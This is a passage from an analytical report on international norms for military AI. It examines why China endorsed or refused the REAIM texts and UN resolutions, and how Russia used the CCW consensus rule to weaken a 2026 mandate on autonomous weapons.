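This case also has good rival explanations. Avery Goldstein's *An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy* (2003) argues that Beijing set out to reassure its neighbours in the later 1990s because its assertiveness had begun to alarm them, and the United States could exploit that alarm to contain China. He and Feng (2025) describe "institutional balancing", in which states compete for security, power and influence through international institutions. On this view, China may have valued the forum as a place to build influence against the United States. Chinese diplomats would have said many of the same things whether they had changed their minds or were carrying out either strategy, so the forum is weaker evidence than the test ban, where China gave up something that outsiders could observe.

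China has also changed since Johnston studied it. He chose it partly because it had joined international institutions late and quickly, and newcomers are the easiest to socialise. Finnemore and Sikkink likewise expect states that feel insecure about their standing to take up new norms most eagerly. China is now a much stronger power with decades of experience in arms-control talks, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's long experience. Military AI may still be new enough that some officers have no fixed views on it, which is an argument for starting technical talks early. But Johnston thinks the forum persuaded mostly diplomats, and the PLA would have to follow any rule on drones.

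### A scale of buy-in

Motives are hard to observe, so signs of buy-in that outsiders can check are more useful. The scale below runs from weakest to strongest.

| Step | Observable sign | How it could happen without buy-in |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | The state sends officials, including military officers, to the talks | It wants information, or a chance to obstruct |
| Endorsing | It signs the text or votes for it | It wants credit for a promise that costs nothing |
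| Co-writing | It submits drafts, hosts meetings and accepts changes to its own proposals | It is shaping a rule to restrict others |
| Writing into doctrine | The rule appears in manuals, training and orders for new equipment | Commanders know that nobody enforces the manual |
| Complying at a cost | It delays a weapon, gives one up or forgoes an advantage because of the rule | The cost is smaller than it looks |

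States don't always move up the scale in order. China helped write the test ban and stopped testing, but did not ratify it. The United States never joined the mine ban but for decades largely behaved as if it had. States can also move back down. American officials wrote the Political Declaration and gave their own forces principles for reliable AI, but by 2026 the Defense Department was treating AI testing as an obstacle to remove. China endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023 and declined the next two, while the United States endorsed the first two and declined the third.

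An endorsement proves little because a state that intends to ignore a rule also has reasons to endorse it. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, discuss "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to gain reputation or a place in the discussions without changing its behaviour. Vague texts make this easier because a government can hardly break a promise if it can choose what the promise means. Critics have complained that neither the first REAIM text nor the Political Declaration defines "responsible" AI.

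A state's endorsement of a rule can be weak evidence that it will comply, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to keep a rule or ignore it. Suppose also that nine in ten states that intend to keep the rule would endorse it, as would seven in ten that intend to ignore it. After an endorsement, the observer's estimate that the state will comply rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If the state instead delays a new weapon because of the rule, which six in ten sincere states would do but only one in ten insincere ones, the estimate rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Failing to endorse is also ambiguous, since a state may object to who wrote the text or to one clause in it.

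### What makes military AI harder

A norm spreads more easily when it is clear and specific, when people can see a short chain from an act to an injured victim, and when it resembles an older norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research showing that the ban on chemical weapons gained strength from the older prohibition on poison. Clear norms are harder to write for military AI because the term covers so many technologies and uses. Sweijs and Romansky advise negotiators to choose a definition of AI that fits the situations a particular norm covers, rather than seek a perfect one. A rule about how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, for example, barely needs a definition of AI.

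Sweijs and Romansky see a related problem, which is that the technology changes while governments take the time they need to write careful rules. Women's suffrage could take eighty years to reach its tipping point because the meaning of a vote stayed much the same. Rules about conduct should remain useful longer than rules about particular kinds of software, since a safe distance between ships does not depend on which model steers them.

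Private companies design much of the technology behind military AI, which also depends on data, computer chips and skilled people from many places. A defence ministry can promise to test its systems but may rely on a supplier to tell it what changed in the latest version. Company engineers as well as military officers would therefore have to internalise the norm, and the two professions learn different habits.

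Great-power rivalry directly affects whether states adopt a norm. Sweijs and Romansky note that governments hesitate to accept limits while they are unsure how much military advantage AI will bring. Disputes in one field can also reduce cooperation in another. For example, a state may restrict chip exports because it fears they will strengthen a rival's weapons, and the rival then has less reason to cooperate on safety.

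Verification is the hardest of the problems they list, and the difficulty weakens social influence in particular. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, so a government that breaks a test ban risks public shame. AI often leaves no visible trace. A weapon can look the same with or without it, operators can switch between modes, and a software update can change a system after an inspector has left. When Israel used targeting software such as Lavender in Gaza, outsiders had difficulty establishing how far the software had determined the choice of targets. If Johnston is right that concern for reputation brought China into the test ban, the same pressure should work better on AI rules that cover visible conduct, such as manoeuvres at sea, than on rules about what happens inside a command post.

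### Self-interest, dilution and rules aimed at others

Sceptics say that great powers obey only the rules that suit them. The Chinese record does not refute this, since self-interest can explain much of China's behaviour in all three cases. Finnemore and Sikkink think the contrast between norms and interests is exaggerated, because campaigners act strategically to change what governments see as their interest. That is probably right, but it makes the argument hard to settle, since almost any behaviour is then consistent with it. The dispute matters more for limits on capability than for encounter rules, which can last even if governments' views do not change.

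Another worry is that a state may adapt a norm until it no longer constrains that state. Localisation always involves some cutting, and Acharya requires that it leave the norm's core intact, but the state doing the cutting will have its own opinion about what the core is. Suppose navies agree that uncrewed vessels must stay 500 metres from other countries' ships. A Chinese version could present this as good seamanship and cite Chinese regulations for it without weakening the rule. But if it exempted all waters a state claims as its own, the rule would be almost useless in the South China Sea, where the claims overlap. One test is whether the adapted rule still forbids anything the state would otherwise have wanted to do.

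A state may also champion a norm to bind others. *Alternate Norms*, a paper on rival norms outside the West, argues that regional and global powers create parallel norms and institutions to establish their own dominance. A government that is behind in some technology has reason to call for limits on it, and one that is ahead may prefer rules that preserve its lead. Chinese and Russian officials can reasonably suspect such motives behind American texts, just as Americans suspect them behind Chinese and Russian ones. Influence also runs in both directions. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022), a study of China and Russia, draws on Johnston's finding that China and the United States each conform to some parts of the liberal order and contest others, which makes it hard to tell who is socialising whom.

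A norm can still be worth having when states promote it for selfish reasons. He and Feng find that competition between Washington and Beijing through institutions in the Asia-Pacific has kept those institutions active and given states in the region new incentives to cooperate. A government that campaigns for a rule is also easier to embarrass if it then breaks that rule. Psychologists have found that people dislike appearing inconsistent with a public commitment, and Johnston's chapter treats such commitments as one reason attitudes last. A state shows its sincerity most clearly by following the rule where it has the upper hand. If China proposed a rule for drone ships, the test would be whether its own vessels followed it around a smaller neighbour such as the Philippines. An American proposal would deserve the same test off the coast of a country that could not retaliate.

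## What China has signed and refused, and why

China has stated its position on military AI in writing since 2016. Its diplomats support human control of weapons, the laws of war and a treaty against some autonomous weapons. But China has endorsed only one of the three REAIM texts, has not joined the Political Declaration, and abstains when the UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons.

### A ban on a very small class of weapons

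China submitted its early papers on autonomous weapons to the CCW. It supported a legally binding protocol in the 2016 paper *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*. In 2018 it proposed defining autonomous weapons by five features, a definition that the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls somewhat narrow.

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control at any stage, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of the conditions or target, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. China suggested that states work towards a legal ban on weapons with all five features, modelled on the CCW protocol against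 blinding lasers.

This ban covers only weapons that have all five features. Even a lethal weapon free of human control falls outside it if it lacks any of the other three. The ban would not cover a drone that chose its own victims but could be recalled, or a missile that could not be recalled but attacked only radars.

The ban would cover only weapons that few commanders would want, because they cannot be stopped, attack regardless of target and behave in ways their makers did not expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to what states have accepted.

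The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, also reads the features as cumulative. Its *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says that a weapon lacking any one of them may be autonomous as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement.

China's paper is stricter than that in one respect. It describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that are always under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. The missile that nobody can recall fits neither this description nor the banned class, so other governments could ask Chinese diplomats how the paper applies to such weapons.

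The standard is weak because each country would apply it itself, deciding on its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its "national situation". China argues in the same paper that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and even the peaceful use of technology. It wants the talks to leave aside highly autonomous systems that do not kill, such as reconnaissance drones. It also wants them to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. These distinctions are reasonable, but each could become an exemption.

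Still, China's position had broadened since 2018. It had then defined autonomous weapons by the five features, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count. In 2022 China accepted that weapons outside the banned class also need regulation, though it left each state to regulate its own.

### From autonomous weapons to military AI

In December 2021 China submitted a paper to the CCW on military AI as a whole, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). A Western defence ministry could have written much of it. It calls on states to keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, train operators, hold humans responsible and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences may be serious.

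In other, more political passages, China asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It opposes "drawing ideological lines", stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up barriers in science and technology. These last demands seem to be more about American restrictions on selling advanced technology to China than about any weapon.

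China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 covers AI in general and added little on military uses. The Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), a submission to the UN, summarises the initiative's military part as a call for all countries, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly.

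That submission, from April 2025, also groups China's views under five principles: prudence and responsibility, a people-centred approach, "AI for good", agile governance and multilateralism. Agile governance means stricter rules for riskier systems without obstructing innovation. China also proposed a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, which is close to Western ideas about test and evaluation.

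In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. According to the Foreign Ministry's English account of it, human beings rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war, and weapons must stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That reason fits the Communist Party's interest in keeping weapons under its command. China also promises in the white paper not to enter an AI arms race, while it continues to build AI into its forces and prepares for the worst case.

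Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as an attempt to shape the rules in new fields such as AI and outer space, and finds its embrace of transparency selective. The white paper's treatment of international law gives some reason to take its AI passages seriously. On military AI, China accepts without qualification that states must comply with international humanitarian law, whereas on cyberspace it is "prudent" about applying the law of armed conflict and prefers new legal instruments.

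Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, repeated this position at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. According to the official readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called China's concept "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and went through the five principles of the 2025 submission in the same order. He also said China would keep its policy transparent and was already using military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work.

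China's principles have barely changed in five years, but its recent statements omit some of its more specific commitments. The 2021 paper demanded that people be able to suspend weapons at any time, called for restrictions on the military use of AI data, and warned against premature use. None of these points appears in the 2025 submission, the white paper's passage on military AI or the readout of Li's remarks. China has not renounced them, and its 2025 submission still cites the 2021 paper with approval. The omissions still matter because outsiders can more easily check whether a weapon has a working stop command than whether it is "people-centred".

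### What China signed

Each REAIM summit has produced a text: a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and Pathways to Action in A Coruña in 2026. About sixty countries endorsed each of the first two, according to CFR. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the two later texts.

The United States announced its Political Declaration at the same summit in The Hague. Its endorsers promise, among other things, to review AI weapons for legality, test them, be able to switch them off and train the people who use them. China had published similar aims about fourteen months earlier, but neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

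The General Assembly has two separate series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons, which Austria put forward in 2024, and one on military AI, which South Korea and the Netherlands lead. The table shows the votes alongside the endorsements. UN press summaries name only the states that oppose a text or abstain, so "for or absent" marks a state they do not name. Vote totals list votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

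| Text | Date | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | Feb 2023 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Wrote it |
| REAIM, Seoul | Sept 2024 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons (166–3–15) | Dec 2024 | Abstained | Against | For or absent |
| Assembly on military AI (159–2–5) | Dec 2024 | For or absent | Against | For |
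| Assembly on autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Dec 2025 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Assembly on military AI (167–5–5) | Dec 2025 | For or absent | Against | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

The 2024 vote totals come from the UN's voting records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). The 2025 totals come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China very probably voted for the military AI resolution in 2024, since it submitted its views in April 2025 in response to that resolution's request.

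Both resolutions returned in the autumn of 2026. The autonomous weapons text received 163 votes in favour, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The military AI text passed for a third year, according to the South Korean government (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). These overall results do not show how China, Russia and the United States voted.

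China did not vote against any of the four resolutions in the table, whereas Russia opposed them all. China's abstention on autonomous weapons was not unusual in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) also lists India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states as abstaining, most of which have reason to fear Russia. A year later only seven countries abstained, and Poland was the only one of these eight to do so again.

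In a CCW paper of November 2025, China (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. The 2025 Assembly resolution urged the CCW's own members to finish their draft elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations", so China's preference for that forum probably doesn't explain its abstention. China may have objected to the prospect of negotiations on a text broader than the ban it had proposed. This is a guess from the wording, since states can abstain without giving a reason.

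### The reasons offered

The readout of Li's remarks gives principles but does not explain why China refused the A Coruña text. The closest thing to an official explanation is in the white paper, where China argues that the UN should play the pivotal role in rules for new technologies, with every country taking part and developing countries having more say. China objects to "discriminatory and exclusive" rules and codes of conduct made by blocs of countries. It says these cannot replace universal norms and must not become an excuse for "sanctioning and suppressing other nations".

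Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gives more specific reasons in an article that Geopolitechs summarises. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so Jin is unlikely to stray far from the official line, but Jin is a commentator whose views do not commit the government.

Jin's first complaint is that principles such as "responsible use" are vague. That is true, but China's own papers use "prudent and responsible" and "AI for good", which are no easier to apply than "responsible by design" in the A Coruña text. Vagueness would also normally make a text easier to sign.

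Jin also argues that the text could entrench Western technological dominance, that some provisions may carry an ideological bias, and that nothing in it offsets the advantage of states that moved early. The list of endorsers only partly fits this argument, since it is mostly European but, according to REAIM, also includes Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana, Senegal, Morocco, Ecuador and the Philippines. Pakistan is one of China's closest military partners and evidently did not see the text as a means of entrenching Western dominance.

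Jin writes candidly that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable constraints. No Chinese official gives this reason in the papers of 2021 to 2025 or in the A Coruña readout, but it is plausible. A state that is behind loses more than the leader does from rules that freeze their current positions. Jin thinks Washington refused for the opposite reason, to protect its lead. If both explanations are right, none of the strongest powers has an obvious reason to support such a text.

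This account is in tension with Jin's other claim, that both governments saw little value in a text without binding force, because such a text can hardly hold back China's engineers. The white paper's line about sanctions suggests how the two complaints might be compatible. A voluntary standard can later become a condition for buying chips or joining a supply chain, and a country that has endorsed the standard will then find it hard to dispute. Whether anyone planned to use the REAIM texts this way is a separate question, but the suspicion is not absurd for a government already under technology restrictions.

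Finally, Jin describes two obstacles that Beijing and Washington share: compliance is hard to verify, and the technology changes faster than the rules. Both points are sound, but neither explains a refusal to sign, because both applied equally to the Call to Action, which the two countries endorsed.

### Authorship or content

The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are a good comparison for the A Coruña text because they share much of its wording and the Netherlands and South Korea backed both.

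| Subject | Assembly resolutions of 2024 and 2025 | A Coruña text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Applies "throughout the life cycle" of military AI | States should comply "throughout the life cycles" of military AI |
| Dangers | Arms races, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, spread to armed groups | Miscalculation, bias, loss of control, escalation |
| Help for poorer states | Narrow the divides between countries | Narrow the gaps between and within regions |
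| What armed forces should do | Nothing specific; states make efforts to address opportunities and challenges | Test systems, review weapons for legality, keep audit trails, report incidents |
| What states should share | Their views, in writing and at a three-day meeting | Policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review; possibly visits to facilities |

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) refers to humanitarian law and human rights law in almost the same terms as REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026). The two texts differ on how the principles would apply within the armed forces. At A Coruña, endorsers of the REAIM text agreed that it was time to put the principles into operation, and recommended changes to doctrine, procurement and, where relevant, rules of engagement. They also encouraged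 each state to name an official responsible for military AI.

Many of these recommendations already appear in China's own papers, including training for operators, risk assessment, testing by level of risk and human responsibility. China's wording on human control is firmer, since it asks that weapons always remain under human control, while REAIM's endorsers accept that the "nature and degree" of human involvement may vary with the situation. The larger gap is in openness. China offers dialogue in its papers but does not suggest that foreigners might visit a facility or learn how the PLA reviews a weapon.

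The A Coruña text makes mild demands. Confidence-building is voluntary, and endorsers share information only where consistent with national security. China could probably have signed and done very little. Its refusal suggests that it either takes such wording seriously or does not want to strengthen REAIM as a place where states make rules.

China's past choices help to separate these explanations. It accepted the Call to Action, which came out of a summit hosted by a NATO member. It should have refused that text if it objected to Western authorship, or if it mainly wanted to keep rule-making inside the UN. The second aim should also have led it to support the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, which it did not do. Both inside and outside the UN, China accepted general texts that required little of its forces or its negotiators. It held back from the A Coruña text, which would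 have affected military procedure, and from the resolutions that pointed towards negotiations on particular weapons.

A text's content therefore explains China's decisions better than its authorship does, though the evidence is thin. There are only a handful of cases, and people can disagree about how demanding a text is. The Seoul text is the hardest to classify, because REAIM itself describes it as a statement of principles yet to be put into practice. Relations between Washington and Beijing also changed over these years. The effect of American authorship in particular remains untested, because the Political Declaration was both American and fairly specific. A useful test would be to add a few of the A Coruña recommendations, such as crisis communication, to a UN resolution and see whether China still supports it.

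### Rules for others

A harsher reading is that China backs rules that restrict its rivals and spare its own programmes. Its proposed ban would require the PLA to give up almost nothing. Its appeal to renounce "absolute military advantage" would most constrain whichever country is ahead, which was the United States at the time of the 2021 paper. Removing technological barriers, as China demands, would help Chinese companies buy what they need. China would let each state decide how to regulate the weapons that the PLA might want.

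All of this fits the harsher reading, and so does some of China's voting. But China did not vote for the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, as a government that cared only about embarrassing Washington would have done. The United States had just come out against the resolution, 164 countries supported it, and it was not binding, so voting for it would have been easy propaganda. China apparently thought the process might one day produce a rule it would have to follow. This implies that it wants to protect its own programmes, but also that it does not support everything that would make it look good.

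The phrase about suspending weapons "at any time" is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it could constrain China's own forces. Nobody can suspend an uncrewed submarine that is out of radio contact, and an enemy can jam the link to a drone. If China applied its 2022 wording to the PLA, it would have to redesign such systems, keep them close enough to control, or do without them. But the Foreign Ministry, which writes China's papers, does not command the PLA, and each country can interpret the promise for itself, so the wording is not evidence of restraint unless the PLA changes what it builds.

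Chinese officials could be similarly suspicious of American texts such as the Political Declaration. It came from a leading military power and bans no weapon, so they could see it as a way to make the American approach the world's standard.

### The American withdrawal

Until 2025 the United States had the best record of the three, including a vote for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. Under the Trump administration it voted against a successor resolution whose main practical step was a three-day meeting. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Klare links the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's dislike of international controls.

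The United States continued to withdraw in 2026. Like China, it sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul, and in June it skipped the Geneva meeting it had voted against.

Support for REAIM dropped from about sixty countries in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. China cannot have directly caused the drop, because it was not among the sixty. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for CFR, attribute much of the decline to uncertainty about the United States. Governments that are no longer sure of their relationship with Washington find it harder to sign a statement that a great power may oppose. Some governments may only have been slow to sign, since ten more countries endorsed the text after the summit.

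This weakens the claim that China is the obstacle to norms on military AI. At the UN in 2025, the opposition came from Russia, the United States and a few smaller states. But American support probably would not have persuaded China to join, since China declined to endorse the Seoul text in 2024 even though the United States endorsed it.

The American reversal has also made China's position easier to maintain. While the United States and Russia vote no, China can abstain or support general texts, appear moderate and avoid saying how far it would go. The same thing happened at the CCW in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) traced the weak outcome there to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A government that wanted to test China's stated support for a treaty would first have to overcome American and Russian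 opposition to a draft.

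## Russia's objections and the consensus rule in Geneva

Russia has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons more openly than China has. It has endorsed none of the REAIM texts, voted against all four General Assembly resolutions compared above, and in November 2026 blocked a mandate for the CCW's members to "negotiate". Yet Russia wants to stay in the CCW. In 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it remained dedicated to its obligations under the convention, according to a United Nations transcript. In the CCW, unlike in the Assembly, Russia can block any decision alone.

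### The case for existing law

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The law's duties to protect civilians apply whatever weapon an army uses. JURIST reports that Russia repeated the argument at the November conference and cited a paper it submitted to the CCW in 2024. In that paper, Russia said the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework.

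The argument has some merit. The CCW's expert group, which includes Russia, agreed in 2019 that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Those existing duties apply now, while a new treaty would need a definition that governments could argue about for years.

Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. To judge whether a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians, a commander weighs the facts of a particular time and place. If the weapon picks its target an hour later, those facts may have changed. Existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search, over what area, or how well its operator must be able to predict what it will do.

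Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants two bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The first, on autonomous weapons that target people, would go well beyond existing law, which allows armies to attack enemy soldiers. The second, on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, would be closer to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

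Russian diplomats accept that people should keep some control over weapons but want each state to decide what form it takes. In a UN debate in May 2023, one of them acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). China also leaves the details to each state, but it at least says that weapons must always remain under human control. Russia's position gives outsiders almost no standard for judging a Russian weapon.

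### What Russia gains by blocking

The war in Ukraine, which Hiebert calls a laboratory for robot combat, gives Russia an immediate reason to avoid limits. Both armies rely on drones and jam the other side's radio links. A drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is harder to stop, so a rule that required a working link would make Russia's drones easier to stop in a war it is fighting now. Ukraine faces the same pressure, which may help explain why it abstained on the Assembly's 2024 resolution.

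Russia also distrusts forums that Western governments lead or use to criticise it. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia accuses the EU of abusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

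Russia's absence from REAIM was only partly its own choice. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, wrote in C4ISRNET in 2023 that Russia had not been welcome at the first summit. Hiebert lists Russia among the powers that refused to sign the third summit's text, but a government has little reason to endorse a text from talks where it was not welcome. Marijan doubts that an invitation would have helped, because she thinks Russia wants no regulation of emerging technologies, even if it is voluntary. Russia's conduct in the CCW supports her view, since it is a full member there and still resists regulation.

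Russia has supported a new treaty in another field, cybercrime. It campaigned for a convention and circulated its own draft. At Russia's urging, the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to write the convention, and the Assembly adopted the result in 2024. This fits the idea that states accept rules they helped to write, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that Russia accepts rules that suit it.

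The CCW's consensus rule gives Russia a veto, so other governments have to bargain with it. Russia can use this leverage to seek concessions unrelated to autonomous weapons, such as less speaking time for the EU. Other governments can ignore Russia in the General Assembly, where it usually finds only a handful of allies in votes on military AI.

### How consensus lowers ambition

Unlike many international bodies, the CCW does not let its members vote when talks break down. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus there has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement, which gives "disproportionate leverage" to anyone who withholds agreement. The practice covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can hold up a meeting before it starts.

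Russia has done this repeatedly. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion, it blocked procedural decisions at the expert group for two days, until the Brazilian chair made the meeting informal. Stop Killer Robots complained that this ended the recording and live streaming of the talks. The CCW's annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 also became informal after Russia objected to the role of observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* and Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

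An example with invented numbers shows how the consensus rule limits what states can agree on. Suppose they rank possible mandates from 0, meaning no mandate, to 10, meaning a mandate to negotiate a strict and binding treaty. Russia prefers 2 and dislikes other mandates more the further they are from 2. It will accept anything up to 4, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2. The majority wants 10 but prefers 4 to nothing, so 4 is the most it can get, whether it has 70 members or 127.

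If Russia persuades the others that it wants a 1, they will offer only a 2. A state with a veto therefore gains by seeming more reluctant than it is.

The expert group's 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" of these elements and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how support for the text grew. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them.

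Support for the text grew as provisions were cut from it. American and Russian representatives had several safeguards removed from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

A year earlier, Austria's delegate had warned that a poor definition adopted only for the sake of consensus could damage the talks "for decades or even centuries". The American delegate replied that states needed, and could have, both quality and consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which quotes the exchange, expected that delegations would have to choose between a strong instrument and consensus, a prediction that mostly held the following year.

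### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

The conference began with a dispute over its agenda. The week before, Russia had stalled two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any member complained that an observer had broken this condition. Ireland, speaking for the EU, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States and Britain also objected, and both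 meetings ended without an agenda. On the Monday, Russia also blocked the review conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Delegates did discuss the substance that week, and the proposal had clear majority support. By the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) is the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, but the account gives the wording of successive drafts, which the table below sets out.

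| Time | Task in the draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" | Brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that specifies and codifies existing law | Further rules only "where appropriate" |
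| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

By two in the morning, the majority had given up the binding protocol, but Russia still refused to agree. It reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Other delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home to extract concessions abroad. They could not check this, and with the expert group's mandate about to expire, they conceded. In the example above, this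 corresponds to the majority settling for a 2 because it cannot tell whether Russia would have accepted a 4.

The American role is less clear. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Løvold describes both the United States and Russia as weakening the text bit by bit, but attributes the last refusals to Russia alone. Because Russia objected, nobody found out whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate". It may have suited the United States to let Russia take the blame, particularly since Belgium, a NATO ally, was among the sponsors.

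The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. It is to draft the provisions of an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia can object in the group, and again when a later CCW meeting decides whether to adopt the result.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, since the group must now produce an instrument and not only the elements of one. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, as the cybercrime convention shows. But the choice of verb matters less than the lack of a vote, because this group cannot vote if consensus fails, as the committee that wrote that convention could.

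### How far Russia and China agree

Russian and Chinese officials held consultations on military AI in Beijing in early 2024, and Russia's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two countries' approaches were close. Ministries tend to say this about talks with friendly governments, so the two countries' arguments in the CCW are better evidence of how close their approaches are.

China and Russia share several positions. In a CCW paper of November 2025, China called for upholding consensus and for balancing legitimate military needs against humanitarian concerns, much as Russia had in 2024. Both want the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most states want to drop the word "lethal", which could exclude systems not designed to kill. Israel and the United States also insist on keeping it, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, so this shared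 position does not make China and Russia a bloc.

China's and Russia's positions overlap, but they differ on whether there should be new law. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Russia sees no need for one. China has also proposed a narrow ban and endorsed the first REAIM text.

China's part in the November conference is less clear. Løvold does not name it among the states that resisted in the closing days, and neither does the Associated Press report published by ABC News. China may have been willing to accept "negotiate", or content to let Russia object. Its stated condition is consistent with either, since only China decides when conditions are mature.

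This gives treaty supporters a reason to deal with the two governments separately. They could ask Chinese diplomats which conditions are still missing and whether China would accept its own phrase about constant human control as treaty language. A helpful answer would not end the deadlock in the CCW, where Russia has shown that it will block consensus almost alone, but it would matter much more in a forum that decides by vote.

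### What other states can do

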